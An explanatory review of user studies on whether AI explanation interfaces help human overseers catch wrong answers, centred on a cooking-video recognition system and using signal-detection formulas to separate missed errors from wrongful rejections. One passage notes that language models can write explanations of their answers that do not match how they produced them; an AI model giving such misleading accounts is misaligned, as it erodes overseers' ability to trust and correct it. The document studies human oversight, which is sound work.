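# Do explanations help people catch errors in machine-learning answers? What user studies measured and found

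## The question, the four possible outcomes and the cooking-video system

A classifier is a computer program that assigns labels to things, such as "spam" to an email or "carrot" to a photograph. Developers collect examples that already have the right labels, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its own labels mostly match. A deep neural network, the kind of classifier behind most image recognition, can have millions of these numbers, and a person who read them would have almost no idea why the network labeled a particular photograph "carrot". Such networks also make mistakes, and nothing about a label itself shows whether it is right.

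An explanation interface is the part of a system's display that shows grounds for an answer, such as a stretch of video, a score or some highlighted words. Its designers hope that people who see the grounds will notice when they are bad, and so catch wrong answers they would otherwise miss. Testing the software alone cannot show whether people do this, but for a long time that was mostly what researchers did. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey which found that 95 per cent of papers on explainable AI evaluated the accuracy of algorithms and not their use by people.

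A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, for example that an applicant scored low because the CV lists no management experience. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across many inputs, for example how often it gets each kind of object wrong. Someone overseeing a single case has more use for a local explanation. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how it might help. The explanation points to the evidence that weighed most in the output, and the person checks that evidence, finds that the output does not fit it, and grows suspicious. Someone who must repair a system, or decide whether to use it at all, needs a global explanation, because a bias can be invisible in any one answer. But Nourani and colleagues point out that global explanations are hard to produce for complex models. People who get only local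 explanations have to build a mental model, or working idea of what the system does well and badly, from individual answers.

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Langer, Lazar and Baum summarise it, human overseers should understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its outputs correctly, stay aware of their own tendency to overtrust it, and override it when necessary. It is not clear that people can do this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, a 2024 review across several disciplines, found mixed results for human oversight in general, and inconsistent benefits from training overseers or showing them confidence scores. Explanations can even make oversight worse. Hunsicker and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of algorithmic suitability scores, three of which were 40 per cent too low. Participants who saw explanations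 stayed closer to the bad scores than those who saw none.

### Four outcomes

A system's answer is right or wrong, and the person judging it accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful rejection |
| **System is wrong** | Missed error | Caught error |

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal detection task, a term from the study of perception, where an observer has to pick out a faint signal from background noise. Here the signal is a wrong answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies the same idea to the monitoring of AI systems and lists what can stop a person from noticing a relevant cue: a poorly designed interface, too little time, or a lack of attention, motivation or training.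 An explanation interface is meant to make the cue easier to notice.

In signal detection terms, a person can catch more errors simply by growing more suspicious, but will then also reject more right answers. Suppose a system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right. Someone who accepts every answer ends up with 20 wrong. A more suspicious person might catch 10 of the system's errors but also reject 10 of its right answers, and would end up with 20 wrong too. Checking helps only a third person, who catches those 10 errors without rejecting any right answers and ends up with 10 wrong. The error rate doesn't distinguish the first two people. Agreement, the share of questions on which a person's answer matches the system's, does distinguish them (100 per cent against 80), but it rises whether the answers a person accepts are right or wrong.

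Overreliance means accepting system answers one should reject, and it shows up as missed errors. Underreliance means rejecting answers one should accept, and it shows up as wrongful rejections. Researchers also call these patterns misuse and disuse.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output instead of checking it oneself. Nourani and colleagues distinguish harm by omission, when a person overlooks the system's mistake, from harm by commission, when a person follows the system's suggestion despite evidence against it. A missed error alone does not prove that automation bias caused it. Somebody might replay a clip three times, mistake a parsnip for a carrot, and accept a wrong "yes". To distinguish this from automation bias, an experimenter has to know what the person did before answering.

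### The system and its two layers

Researchers at the University of Florida and the University of Texas at Dallas built the system used in the two main studies covered here. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded the work through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2021) describes the system's design and summarises the experiments. *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues, 2023) gives a longer technical account.

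The system answers questions about cooking videos from a public dataset, Textually Annotated Cooking Scenes (TACoS). In a typical video, one person takes a vegetable from the refrigerator, washes it, cuts it and cooks it. Most videos last about two minutes, though some last as long as fifteen. The researchers wanted participants without special expertise, and cooking suits such participants because anyone can judge whether a person on screen has cut a carrot.

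Annotators had labelled every frame by hand. The system represents an activity as a triple of action, object and location, such as (wash, carrot, sink). Every triple must have an action, but the object or location may be "None". The vocabulary has only 28 labels (12 actions, 7 objects, 8 locations and "None"), and the system cannot represent anything outside it.

The system's first layer is GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image-recognition network from the mid-2010s. It originally assigned each picture to one of about a thousand categories. The researchers replaced its last stage with 28 on/off outputs, one for each label, so that "cut", "carrot" and "cutting board" can all be on at once. They then trained it further on the cooking frames. GoogLeNet processes each frame in isolation, so it can output "carrot" for one frame, "orange" for the next and then "carrot" again, even though the food hasn't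 changed.

A second layer corrects errors in GoogLeNet's labels. It treats the labels as readings from an unreliable sensor and infers the most probable true labels. The researchers trained it on frames that had both the annotators' labels and GoogLeNet's, so it could learn the network's common mistakes as well as the usual patterns in kitchen scenes. It is built from cutset networks, which are probabilistic models of which labels tend to occur together.

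A cutset network is structured like a tree. It first splits on one label, such as "cut", with one branch for frames where somebody is cutting and another for frames where nobody is. Each branch has a probability. The branches then split on other labels, and each one ends in a small diagram of the remaining labels, in which each label depends directly on at most one other. In this system, small classifiers compute the branch probabilities anew for each frame from the labels that GoogLeNet gave it.

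A cutset network's simple shape makes exact calculation possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of cutting is 0.9, and that a carrot is present with probability 0.7 if somebody is cutting and 0.2 if not. The probability of a carrot is then 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65, which is exact, given the model. A larger network needs more sums like this, but the work grows only in proportion to the network's size. In models with fewer restrictions on dependencies, an exact answer to the same question can take impossibly long to calculate, so programmers use approximate methods that may be quite inaccurate.

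The calculation is exact only for a single frame, however. The full system also links each frame to the one before it, because activities do not change from one instant to the next, and this link makes exact calculation impractical again. Roy and colleagues therefore work from 100 random samples of how the labels might have run through the video, so the explanations participants saw were close approximations of what the full model implies.

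The second limit, which matters more for catching errors, is that the explanations start from GoogLeNet's labels. If the network took an orange for a carrot, no part of the display shows which pixels were responsible, and Roy and colleagues did not set out to show that. From the labels onward, the cooking system does better than many other methods on veracity, meaning how truthfully an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its answer. Its explanations come from the same layer that gives the answer, while those methods train a separate, simpler model to imitate a neural network and then explain the imitation, with no guarantee that the two match.

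On the test frames, the full system got all three labels right in 81.68% of cases, compared with 79.18% for GoogLeNet alone. It got at least two right in 91.97% of cases, compared with 85.57%. Without the link between frames, the second layer got all three right in only 79.62% of cases, so most of the small gain came from the link. The better reason for having the second layer is that it makes explanations possible. Nearly one case in five had at least one wrong label, and the explanations draw on the same labels, so some explanations were bound to contain mistakes too.

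Even these figures may overstate how well the system performs. All the accounts give 60,313 frames for training and 9,355 for testing, but they differ on where the test frames came from. Nourani and colleagues say they were different frames from the same 17 videos used for training. Roy and colleagues' 2023 account lists 14 videos for training and 3 others for testing. Neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so the test would be much easier if its frames came from the training videos.

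### From a question to an answer

The system does most of its processing before anyone asks a question such as "Did the person cut a carrot on the cutting board?" When a video enters the system, GoogLeNet labels each frame and the second layer computes the most probable activities for that frame. The program then joins consecutive frames with the same top-ranked activity into a segment, averages the probabilities over the segment, and stores the results in a database.

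The question becomes the triple (cut, carrot, cutting board), and the program searches the stored segments for it. The program answers "yes" if the top-ranked activity in at least one segment matches all three parts, and "no" otherwise. If (cut, carrot, plate) ranks first in a segment and (cut, carrot, cutting board) a close second, that segment does not count as a match.

Along with the answer, the viewer gets three explanatory elements:

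- **Video segments.** Coloured bars under the play bar mark the relevant stretches of the video, and the width of a bar shows how long the stretch lasts. Clicking on a bar makes the video jump to its start.
- **Activity combinations.** For the selected segment, a list gives the three most probable triples in order. Roy and colleagues use the example of (cut, carrot, cutting board), then (cut, carrot, plate), then (cut, orange, plate).
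- **Component scores.** Small bar charts show a probability between 0 and 1 for each separate action, object and location. In the same example "cut" might stand at 100 per cent and "carrot" at only 60.

After a "yes", the bars mark the segments where the system found the activity. A viewer who doubts the answer can click, watch a few seconds and see whether the thing on the board is a carrot. The other two elements help the viewer decide what to check. A weak score for "carrot", with an orange third on the list, is a fairly specific reason to check the vegetable rather than the knife work. Over many questions, a viewer might also notice that "orange" often appears as the alternative to "carrot", presumably because of the colour, and learn to distrust the system when it has to tell them apart.

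A "no" is harder to justify, since there is no clip of something not happening. The system shows partial matches instead. It looks first for segments that share two of the three parts with the question, such as cutting a carrot on a plate. If it finds none, it looks for segments that share one part, such as washing a carrot in the sink. If it finds none of those either, it reports that it found no segments. Partial matches can help a viewer catch a wrong "no" if, for example, the object the system labelled a plate is actually a cutting board. They don't help if the system labelled the whole carrot scene as something else, because then no bar marks the part of the video the viewer needs to check. Roy and colleagues concede that their interfaces drew more attention to false positives (activities reported that did not happen) than to false negatives (activities that happened and went unreported).

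The two main studies used slightly different versions of the system. In the 2020 query experiment, participants saw one video and one ready-made yes/no question at a time. The public demonstration in the XAITK collection also works only with questions and videos chosen in advance. The open-ended study, *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), used a model trained on 30 videos with 35 labels. Participants built their own queries from three menus, for action, object and location, and could leave a part open, as in "any action". The program then sorted the whole collection into matching and non-matching videos. The three explanatory elements were the same, but participants saw them only after opening a video, so they got no explanation for a wrongly sorted video they didn't open.

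## Verifying one answer at a time: the query experiment and its false explanations

In the query experiment, Nourani and colleagues tested whether people judge the cooking system's answers better when they can see explanations for them. They recruited 160 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and put 40 in each of four groups. The no-AI group had only the question and a video player. The answer-only group also saw the system's "yes" or "no". The true-explanation group saw the answer together with the coloured bars, activity combinations and component scores the system had produced for that question. The false-explanation group saw the same answer, but with bars, combinations and scores from other questions.

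Everyone worked through four videos with five questions each, in random order. The instructions described a cooking competition in which the system might help the judges. For each question, participants decided with no time limit whether the right answer was "yes" or "no", and then saw the correct answer. The two groups with explanations also rated how helpful each explanation was.

The system answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly. Nourani and colleagues chose the questions to produce this ratio, because they wanted participants to see more mistakes than the system would normally make. The three groups that saw answers all saw the same ones, so any difference between those groups must come from the explanations or from chance.

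The researchers wondered whether any explanation would impress people, since bars and percentages can make a system look intelligent whatever they refer to. To test this, they made false explanations by swapping real ones among the study's questions. If the question was whether somebody cut a carrot on the cutting board, the bars might instead mark the moment when that person opened the refrigerator, with high scores for "open" and "refrigerator". The researchers reviewed the swaps in advance to make sure that none marked a useful part of the video.

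### Errors, time and agreement

The table compares the groups' error per trial (the share of questions a participant got wrong) and time per question. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions of the system had the same effect. Researchers usually call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Comparison | Errors | Time |
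|---|---|---|
| True explanations against answer only | Fewer (p < 0.05) | Faster (p < 0.001) |
| True explanations against no AI | Fewer (p < 0.01) | Faster (p < 0.001) |
| True explanations against false explanations | Fewer (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| False explanations against answer only | More (p < 0.001) | Faster (p < 0.001) |
| False explanations against no AI | More (p < 0.05) | No significant difference |
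| Answer only against no AI | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The true-explanation group made the fewest errors. People shown only the answer did not do significantly better than people with no AI, even though the system was right four times out of five. A bare "yes" doesn't show where in the video to look, so people who wanted to be sure had to search it either way. The study could also have missed a modest benefit, because each group had about 40 people.

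People who saw the false explanations made more errors than people who saw only the answer, and more than people who had no AI, even though the assistant was right 80 per cent of the time. They also worked faster than the answer-only group.

Agreement was highest with true explanations, close to 80 per cent with the answer alone, and lowest with false explanations. All three differences were significant. (The reported test, F(2, 150) = 22.67, implies about 150 people, but these three groups had only 118. This is probably a slip, and a result that strong would be significant with 118 people too.) Nourani and colleagues take this as a sign that true explanations helped people reject the system's wrong answers, but agreement would also rise and errors fall if people simply stopped rejecting right answers.

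Participants rated the false explanations as helpful only slightly less often than the true ones. The type of explanation accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in ratings (F(1, 76) = 4.18), even though the false explanations answered different questions altogether and clearly made people's judgements worse. A developer who tested an interface only by asking users whether they found it helpful could easily have missed the harm.

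### How large the benefit was

Nourani and colleagues show each group's average error and time only in charts, but their test results give some idea of how large the differences were. Roy and colleagues later compared two of the groups, 38 people who saw true explanations and 40 who saw only the answer. They used the Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks participants on a measure and calculates how much the groups' ranks differ. Its statistic, H, was 5.63 for error per trial, 28.1 for time per trial and 8.00 for agreement.

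H grows with the number of participants, so it has to be converted before it shows how big a difference is. A common conversion, with *k* for the number of groups and *n* for the number of participants, is:

effect size = (H − *k* + 1) / (*n* − *k*)

For error this gives (5.63 − 2 + 1) / (78 − 2), or about 0.06, and for time (28.1 − 2 + 1) / (78 − 2), or about 0.36. For agreement it is about 0.09. Roughly speaking, having explanations accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in how people ranked on error, 36 per cent on time and 9 per cent on agreement.

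These statistics mean that if we drew one person at random from each group, the person with explanations would have the lower error rate about 65 per cent of the time (counting ties as half) and would be faster about 85 per cent of the time. If the groups did not differ, both figures would be 50 per cent.

The explanations mostly saved time and improved accuracy only modestly. There was no time limit, so people without explanations could make up for the missing bars by watching more of the video. The gap in accuracy might have been wider if they had been in a hurry, or if the videos had lasted two hours instead of two minutes, but the experiment didn't test either condition.

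The harm from false explanations was larger than the benefit from true ones. With 40 people in each group, a p-value below 0.001 implies at least a 70 per cent chance that a random person given false explanations would have made more errors than a random person given only the answer. Across all four groups, Nourani and colleagues report an H of 28.8 for error and 34.7 for time, equivalent to effect sizes of about 0.17 and 0.21. With the false-explanation group included, the effect on error is nearly three times as large as in the two-group comparison.

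### Reasons or directions

The true explanations may have helped because they revealed something about how the system reached its answer. For instance, a weak component score might have shown a participant which part of the answer to doubt. Roy and colleagues favour a similar account, in which the explanations helped people understand the system and judge when it was correct.

But the bars may have helped simply because they took people to the right moment in the video. A participant could click on a bar, watch five seconds of somebody cutting a carrot and answer "yes" without any idea of how the system works. A bar drawn by a human assistant would have worked just as well.

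Several details support this navigation account. The interface selected the first marked segment by default, and Roy and colleagues describe a video player that jumps to the appropriate segment automatically, so people could reach the relevant seconds without interpreting anything. The large effect on time also fits a navigation aid. After 20 questions, people who had seen true explanations were not significantly better at predicting the system's answers to new questions. They might have been if they had learned how it reasons. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) also mentions a preliminary evaluation of an earlier version, in which users preferred simple visual annotations to detailed probabilities.

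None of this is decisive, because a low score for "carrot" can make someone double-check one answer without helping them predict the next 20. People may also prefer the bars but still get some use from the scores.

The false-explanation group's results don't show whether the bars helped people navigate to the right clip or the scores helped by revealing the system's reasoning, because the researchers swapped the bars, the combinations and the scores all at once. False bars would send people to the wrong clip, and false scores would reveal reasoning about another question. Either would lead people to make more errors, as they did. The results do rule out the possibility that any bars and percentages would have worked, for instance by making the system look clever, because the false explanations would then have raised agreement, and they lowered it.

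To separate the two accounts, a study would need one group that sees bars without scores and another that sees scores without bars. Splitting the existing results by answer would also help. The bars mark only partial matches after a "no", so if they work as a navigation aid, they should help mainly with "yes" answers. The published results combine "yes" and "no" answers.

If the benefit came from navigation, it should carry over to other systems whose explanations can point to evidence people can judge for themselves, such as a passage in a document. There would be much less reason to expect it with a suitability score for a job applicant, where there may be no equivalent of the five-second clip to check.

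### Why the false explanations did harm

Nourani and colleagues interpret the false-explanation results as underreliance. They think people saw explanations that made no sense, lost trust in the system, and quickly answered the opposite of what it had answered. They considered automation bias, since fast work with many errors looks like thoughtless acceptance, but rejected it because people agreed with the system less. They also suggest that poor explanations may have demotivated people, so they put in less effort.

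They worry about the consequences of such distrust outside the laboratory. A less experienced doctor might reject a correct diagnosis because the explanation looked wrong. If a system learned from its users' corrections, people who rejected correct answers could make it less accurate for everyone.

People may also have trusted the false explanations too much. Suppose the system correctly answers that somebody cut a carrot, but the bar leads to a clip of the refrigerator. A participant who assumes that the bar marks the relevant moment watches the clip, sees no carrot and answers "no". The participant has wrongly rejected the system's answer because they relied on its explanation. This would also fit the speed of the false-explanation group, because a short clip takes the same time to watch whether or not it shows the right moment.

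Records of what people watched could help distinguish these possibilities. People who trusted the bars would watch the marked clips and little else, while people who distrusted the system would have reason to ignore the bars and search the video themselves, or to give up and guess. We can't tell from agreement and error alone which of these happened, and both may have.

It is also unclear how much the explanations' veracity affected the results. The false explanations were both untrue to the model and irrelevant to the question. Participants could see that a bar did not fit the question, but not whether it reflected what the model had done, so irrelevance probably caused most of the harm.

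### Explanations that look senseless

An explanation can be true to a model and still make no sense to a person. In 2019, Nourani and colleagues tested how people react to explanations that look senseless. Sixty students reviewed 40 photographs of cats and dogs, each with a label from an imaginary classifier whose accuracy the researchers set at either 70 or 95 per cent. Some students saw red boxes over features such as eyes, ears and paws, which supposedly showed what the classifier had used. Others saw boxes over the background or vague patches of fur, and the rest saw no boxes. The students then predicted whether the classifier would correctly label each of 50 new photographs.

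Students who had seen the senseless boxes expected the classifier to get fewer labels right than either of the other groups did, although it had been equally accurate in all three. Explanation type accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation, a fairly large effect (F(2, 54) = 12.29). When the students estimated the classifier's accuracy directly, those who had seen senseless boxes again gave lower figures than those who had seen none, but the effect was less than half as large. Sensible boxes did not raise students' opinion of the classifier compared with no boxes.

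The researchers describe this as underestimation, because the students expected lower accuracy than they had observed. But a student who saw boxes on the grass had some reason to expect trouble, since a classifier that recognises dogs by the grass behind them might do well on 40 photographs and badly on the next 50. The researchers point out that a strange-looking explanation may accurately describe the model. A designer who moved the boxes to the dog's ears to reassure users would be hiding a real weakness.

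Students rated the senseless boxes much lower than the sensible ones, and this difference accounted for about half of the variation in ratings, compared with about 5 per cent in the cooking experiment. This may be because a box on a patch of grass is obviously irrelevant, whereas a bar under a cooking video looks reasonable until the viewer watches the clip. The cat-and-dog experiment could not show whether explanations help people catch errors, because almost anyone can tell a cat from a dog without help.

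### When explanations support wrong answers

*Imperfections of XAI* (Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) used a harder task, identifying birds, to study how people respond to wrong answers. Its 136 participants, many recruited through birding and conservation groups, each identified 12 birds from photographs. For each bird, they gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer with an explanation and answered again. The explanation was either a written description of the bird or three photographs of birds that the AI treated as similar. The AI was right about six of the 12 birds, and its explanations were correct for half of its right answers and half of its wrong ones.

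An explanation counted as "correct" if it fit the species the AI named, even if the AI named the wrong species. A written description that gave a cerulean warbler a grey head, for example, was incorrect. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler. Three photographs of orange-crowned warblers would have counted as a correct explanation, but the photographs showed Tennessee warblers. The researchers therefore classed the explanation as incorrect, even though it pointed to the right bird.

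This definition helps make sense of an otherwise puzzling result. The researchers used a short test to sort participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts. They then looked at birds that a participant had first identified correctly but the AI had got wrong. Experts who saw photographs kept 57 per cent of these right answers when the explanation was incorrect, but only 29 per cent when it was correct. Three matching photographs of the wrong species apparently made the AI's wrong answer more convincing, while a mismatched set gave experts a reason to doubt it.

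Non-experts were about equally likely to keep their right answers whichever kind of explanation they saw. The photographs had no species names, so participants had to know something about birds to notice a mismatch. Written descriptions did not have the same effect on experts. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that contradictions are easier to spot in pictures than in text.

Correct explanations had the opposite effect when the AI was right and the participant's first answer was wrong. Participants then switched to the right answer more often if the explanation was correct, by 26 percentage points among non-experts looking at photographs.

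Across all participants, the correctness of the explanation had no significant direct effect on the accuracy of final answers, but incorrect explanations do seem to have hurt non-experts. Non-experts who saw photographs got about 49 per cent of birds right when the explanations were correct and 37 per cent when they were incorrect. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind was better than none.

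Bad explanations clearly increased errors in the cooking experiment but had no clear overall effect in the bird study, and one reason may be that the two systems differed in accuracy. In both studies, people seem to have rejected more answers when the explanation did not fit. In the cooking experiment, 16 of the 20 answers were right, so if people became equally more likely to reject right and wrong answers, they would lose four correct answers for every error they caught. In the bird study, half the answers were wrong, so the errors caught and the correct answers lost would roughly cancel out. Nourani and colleagues imagine a medical system that is right 96 per cent of the time. The same change in behaviour would make its users lose 24 correct answers for every error they caught.

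A bad explanation is a useful warning only if it accompanies wrong answers more often than right ones. The cooking system's real explanations might have done this, because they shared their labels with the answers. If the system mistook an orange for a carrot, for example, the bar for "carrot" might lead to the orange. The researchers broke this link when they swapped the explanations, so a mismatch no longer gave any information about whether the answer was right.

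### False explanations that people learn from

*Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) used much the same four conditions as the cooking experiment: no AI, advice alone, advice with correct explanations and advice with incorrect explanations. Its 160 participants had to identify the architectural styles of buildings. When incorrect explanations accompanied correct advice, people performed worse both while they worked with the AI and afterwards, when they had to identify styles without it. Their reasoning about the styles also suffered.

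The cooking experiment could not have detected this kind of harm because participants already knew what a carrot looks like. Someone who cannot tell two architectural styles apart may learn a false rule from an explanation, even when the AI's answer is correct, and keep using that rule after the AI is gone. This can make them less able to catch later wrong answers.

Spitzer and colleagues are particularly concerned about language models, which can write explanations of their own answers that don't match how they produced those answers. Such an explanation may be false and still fit the question. In the cooking experiment, by contrast, the swapped explanations came from other questions, so a participant who watched the marked clip had some chance of noticing that it was the wrong one.

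## Separating missed errors from wrongful rejections

In the query experiment, people who saw true explanations got fewer questions wrong than people who saw only the system's answers. They may not have caught more of the system's errors, though, because error per trial counts missed errors and wrongful rejections in the same way. Nourani and colleagues didn't report the two separately, but they did report agreement. Because the questions were yes/no, readers can work out both rates from the averages for error and agreement.

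### Two averages and two error rates

Let *p* be the share of questions the system answers correctly. The wrongful-rejection rate, *r*, is the share of right answers that people reject. The missed-error rate, *a*, is the share of wrong answers that they accept. Error per trial, *E*, is then

*E* = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*a*

and agreement, *A*, is

*A* = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

A missed error raises both averages, because the person is wrong and also agrees with the system. A wrongful rejection raises error but lowers agreement. Adding the two equations therefore removes *r*, and subtracting one from the other removes *a*:

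*a* = (*E* + *A* − *p*) / (2(1 − *p*))

*r* = (*p* − *A* + *E*) / (2*p*)

The equations work only when there are two possible answers. Someone who rejects a wrong "yes" must answer "no", which is right. But someone naming a bird could reject the system's wrong species and choose another wrong one, and then the first equation would not hold.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) derived equivalent equations in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* and applied them to earlier experiments. In one, the system was right about 57 per cent of the time. People decided correctly in 59.5 per cent of cases without explanations, in 56.9 per cent when explanations highlighted features relevant to the task, and in 58.0 per cent when they highlighted gendered features. Both kinds of explanation seem to have done slight harm, but they changed the mix of errors differently. For every 100 decisions, the task-relevant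 highlights added 2.0 missed errors and 0.6 wrongful rejections, while the gendered highlights added 2.3 wrongful rejections and removed 0.8 missed errors. These differences are small, but a designer would need to know about them to fix the two interfaces, and the accuracy figures alone don't show them.

### Applying the formulas to the query experiment

Compared with the answer alone, true explanations lowered error and raised agreement. Both changes reduce *r*, so people must have rejected fewer right answers.

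The missed-error rate depends on the sum of error and agreement, so people caught more errors only if agreement rose by less than error fell. Suppose error fell by 5 percentage points. If agreement rose by 3 points, the missed-error rate fell by 2 / 0.4, or 5 points. If agreement rose by 5 points, the missed-error rate stayed the same, and if agreement rose by 8 points, people missed more errors.

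Nourani and colleagues give the averages only in charts, so we can't tell which of these happened. Roy and colleagues' statistics show a somewhat larger effect on agreement than on error, which doesn't support the idea that people caught more errors. But those statistics compare people's ranks rather than percentage points, so we can't use them in the formulas.

Each extra error a person catches lowers their agreement with the system, so the rise in agreement does not support Nourani and colleagues' conclusion that explanations helped people identify the system's errors. The system answered 16 of the 20 questions correctly, so someone who judged every answer perfectly would agree with it 80 per cent of the time. People who saw only the answer already agreed with it close to 80 per cent of the time. If true explanations raised agreement above 80 per cent, then among the people who saw them,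 missed errors outnumbered wrongful rejections.

The false explanations raised error and lowered agreement, so they must have led people to reject more right answers. This supports part of Nourani and colleagues' account, in which people relied on the system too little. The missed-error rate could have risen or fallen. It rose if error increased by more than agreement fell.

All of this assumes that both averages cover the same trials and that the system was right on 80 per cent of them. Nourani and colleagues removed trials that took an unusual amount of time, using separate limits for each group. If people took longest over questions the system got wrong, the filter would have removed more of those, and *p* would be above 0.8 for the remaining trials. Small discrepancies matter because the formula for *a* divides by 0.4, so a change of one percentage point in either average moves the missed-error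 rate by 2.5 points. If the system were right 98 per cent of the time, the same change would move it by 25 points. Anyone with the record of each trial can avoid the problem by counting the two kinds of mistake directly.

### An invented example

The following numbers are invented, but they follow the query experiment's pattern of lower error and higher agreement. A system answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 80 right.

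| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Error per trial | 20% | 12% |
| Agreement | 78% | 86% |
| Missed-error rate | 45% | 45% |
| Wrongful-rejection rate | 13.75% | 3.75% |
| Wrong answers caught, out of 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 80 | 11 | 3 |

The missed-error rate is 0.45 both without explanations, (0.20 + 0.78 − 0.8) / 0.4, and with them, (0.12 + 0.86 − 0.8) / 0.4. With explanations, the wrongful-rejection rate falls from 0.22 / 1.6, or about 0.14, to 0.06 / 1.6, or about 0.04.

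People make 40 per cent fewer mistakes with the explanations because they wrongly reject eight fewer right answers. That is useful, but people catch no more of the system's errors than before, so the explanations don't help if people are there to stop those errors from getting through.

### Sensitivity and criterion

In signal detection terms, how many wrong answers a person catches depends on how well they can tell wrong answers from right ones and how suspicious an answer must look before they reject it.

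We can think of every answer as arousing some degree of suspicion in the viewer. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. In the simplest model, suspicion follows a bell curve for right answers and another of the same width for wrong answers, centred at a higher level of suspicion. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines sensitivity, or *d′*, as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. If *d′* is zero, the person can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

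The person rejects any answer that looks more suspicious than some threshold. The criterion, *c*, is the distance of that threshold from the midpoint between the two curves. A positive *c* means that the person rejects an answer only if it looks fairly suspicious.

To calculate both, let *z*(*x*) be the point on a standard bell curve that has a share *x* of the curve below it. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

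*d′* = *z*(1 − *a*) − *z*(*r*)

*c* = −(*z*(1 − *a*) + *z*(*r*)) / 2

In the invented example, people catch 55 per cent of wrong answers both with and without explanations, and *z*(0.55) is about 0.13. Without explanations, *z*(*r*) is about −1.09, so *d′* is about 1.22 and *c* about 0.48. With explanations, *z*(*r*) is about −1.78, so *d′* rises to 1.91 and *c* to 0.83.

With explanations, people become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but they also become more reluctant to reject answers. As a result, they accept more right answers but catch no more errors. If they had continued to reject 13.75 per cent of right answers, their higher sensitivity would have let them catch about 16 of the 20 errors instead of 11. An experiment can therefore show that explanations improve sensitivity without showing that they help people catch more errors.

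Some researchers treat correct advice as the signal, which reverses the sign of *c*. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for instance, a negative *c* means people accept advice readily. Under that convention, the criterion in the example would move from −0.48 to −0.83, while *d′* would stay the same.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real experiment that resembles the invented one but doesn't show better discrimination. Explanations significantly raised the rate at which people followed correct advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. The rate at which they overrode wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, which was not a significant change. So people followed both kinds of advice a little more often, and the difference between the two increases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.387). The paper explicitly warns against reading the result as better discrimination. To claim that,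 researchers have to test whether the two changes differ from each other, because one being significant and the other not doesn't show that they differ.

*Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI had extracted. Both the information people received beforehand and the design of the task display had significant effects on error detection.

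### When the system is almost always right

Suppose the people in the invented example keep the rates they reached with explanations, but the system is now right 98 per cent of the time, on 980 of 1,000 questions. People catch 11 of the 20 errors and miss 9. They also reject 3.75 per cent of the right answers, or about 37. In total, they make about 46 mistakes (roughly 4.6 per cent). Someone who copied every answer would make 20 (2 per cent).

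When the system was right 80 per cent of the time, the same people with the same explanations did better than they would have by copying its answers, making 12 mistakes per 100 questions instead of 20. The only difference was the base rate of errors, meaning the share of the system's answers that are wrong. At these rates of missed errors and wrongful rejections, checking stops reducing total mistakes once the system is right more than about 93.6 per cent of the time. A study that uses a system with 80 per cent accuracy, as the query experiment did, could therefore show a benefit that would become a harm if people behaved the same way with a more accurate system.

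Schoeffer and colleagues show that to beat a system with accuracy *p*, a person has to agree with it on more than 2*p* − 1 of the questions. At 98 per cent accuracy, that means accepting more than 96 per cent of its answers. The people in the example accept only about 95.2 per cent. Even if all 20 wrong answers were among the 48 or so they rejected, they would also have rejected about 28 right ones, and would still do worse than someone who accepted every answer.

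People who knew that errors were very rare might reasonably require more evidence before rejecting an answer. Under the bell-curve model, a person with a *d′* of 1.91 who wanted only to minimise mistakes should raise *c* to about 2.04. They would then make about 18.6 mistakes per 1,000 questions, barely fewer than by copying every answer, and would catch fewer than three of the 20 errors. *Beyond AI advice* makes the related point that even people who can hardly tell good advice from bad can do well by accepting most of it, if the AI is more accurate than they are.

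Any study that claims a benefit for explanations should at least compare its participants with someone who accepts every answer the system gives. A person who does worse than that is adding mistakes overall. But someone who accepts every answer catches no errors, so this comparison can't show whether people are a good safeguard. People can also beat this baseline by luck in a short test. In an example from Schoeffer and colleagues, a system gets seven of 10 questions right, and a person who accepts seven of its answers at random has about an 18 per cent chance of beating it.

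### When one mistake costs more than the other

Total error weights both kinds of mistake equally, though one is often worse. A doctor who rejects a correct "no tumour" may order an unnecessary scan, but accepting a wrong one may leave a cancer untreated. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that in signal detection theory, the best threshold for rejecting an answer depends on how good or bad each outcome is. People should reject answers on weaker evidence when missing an error would do serious harm.

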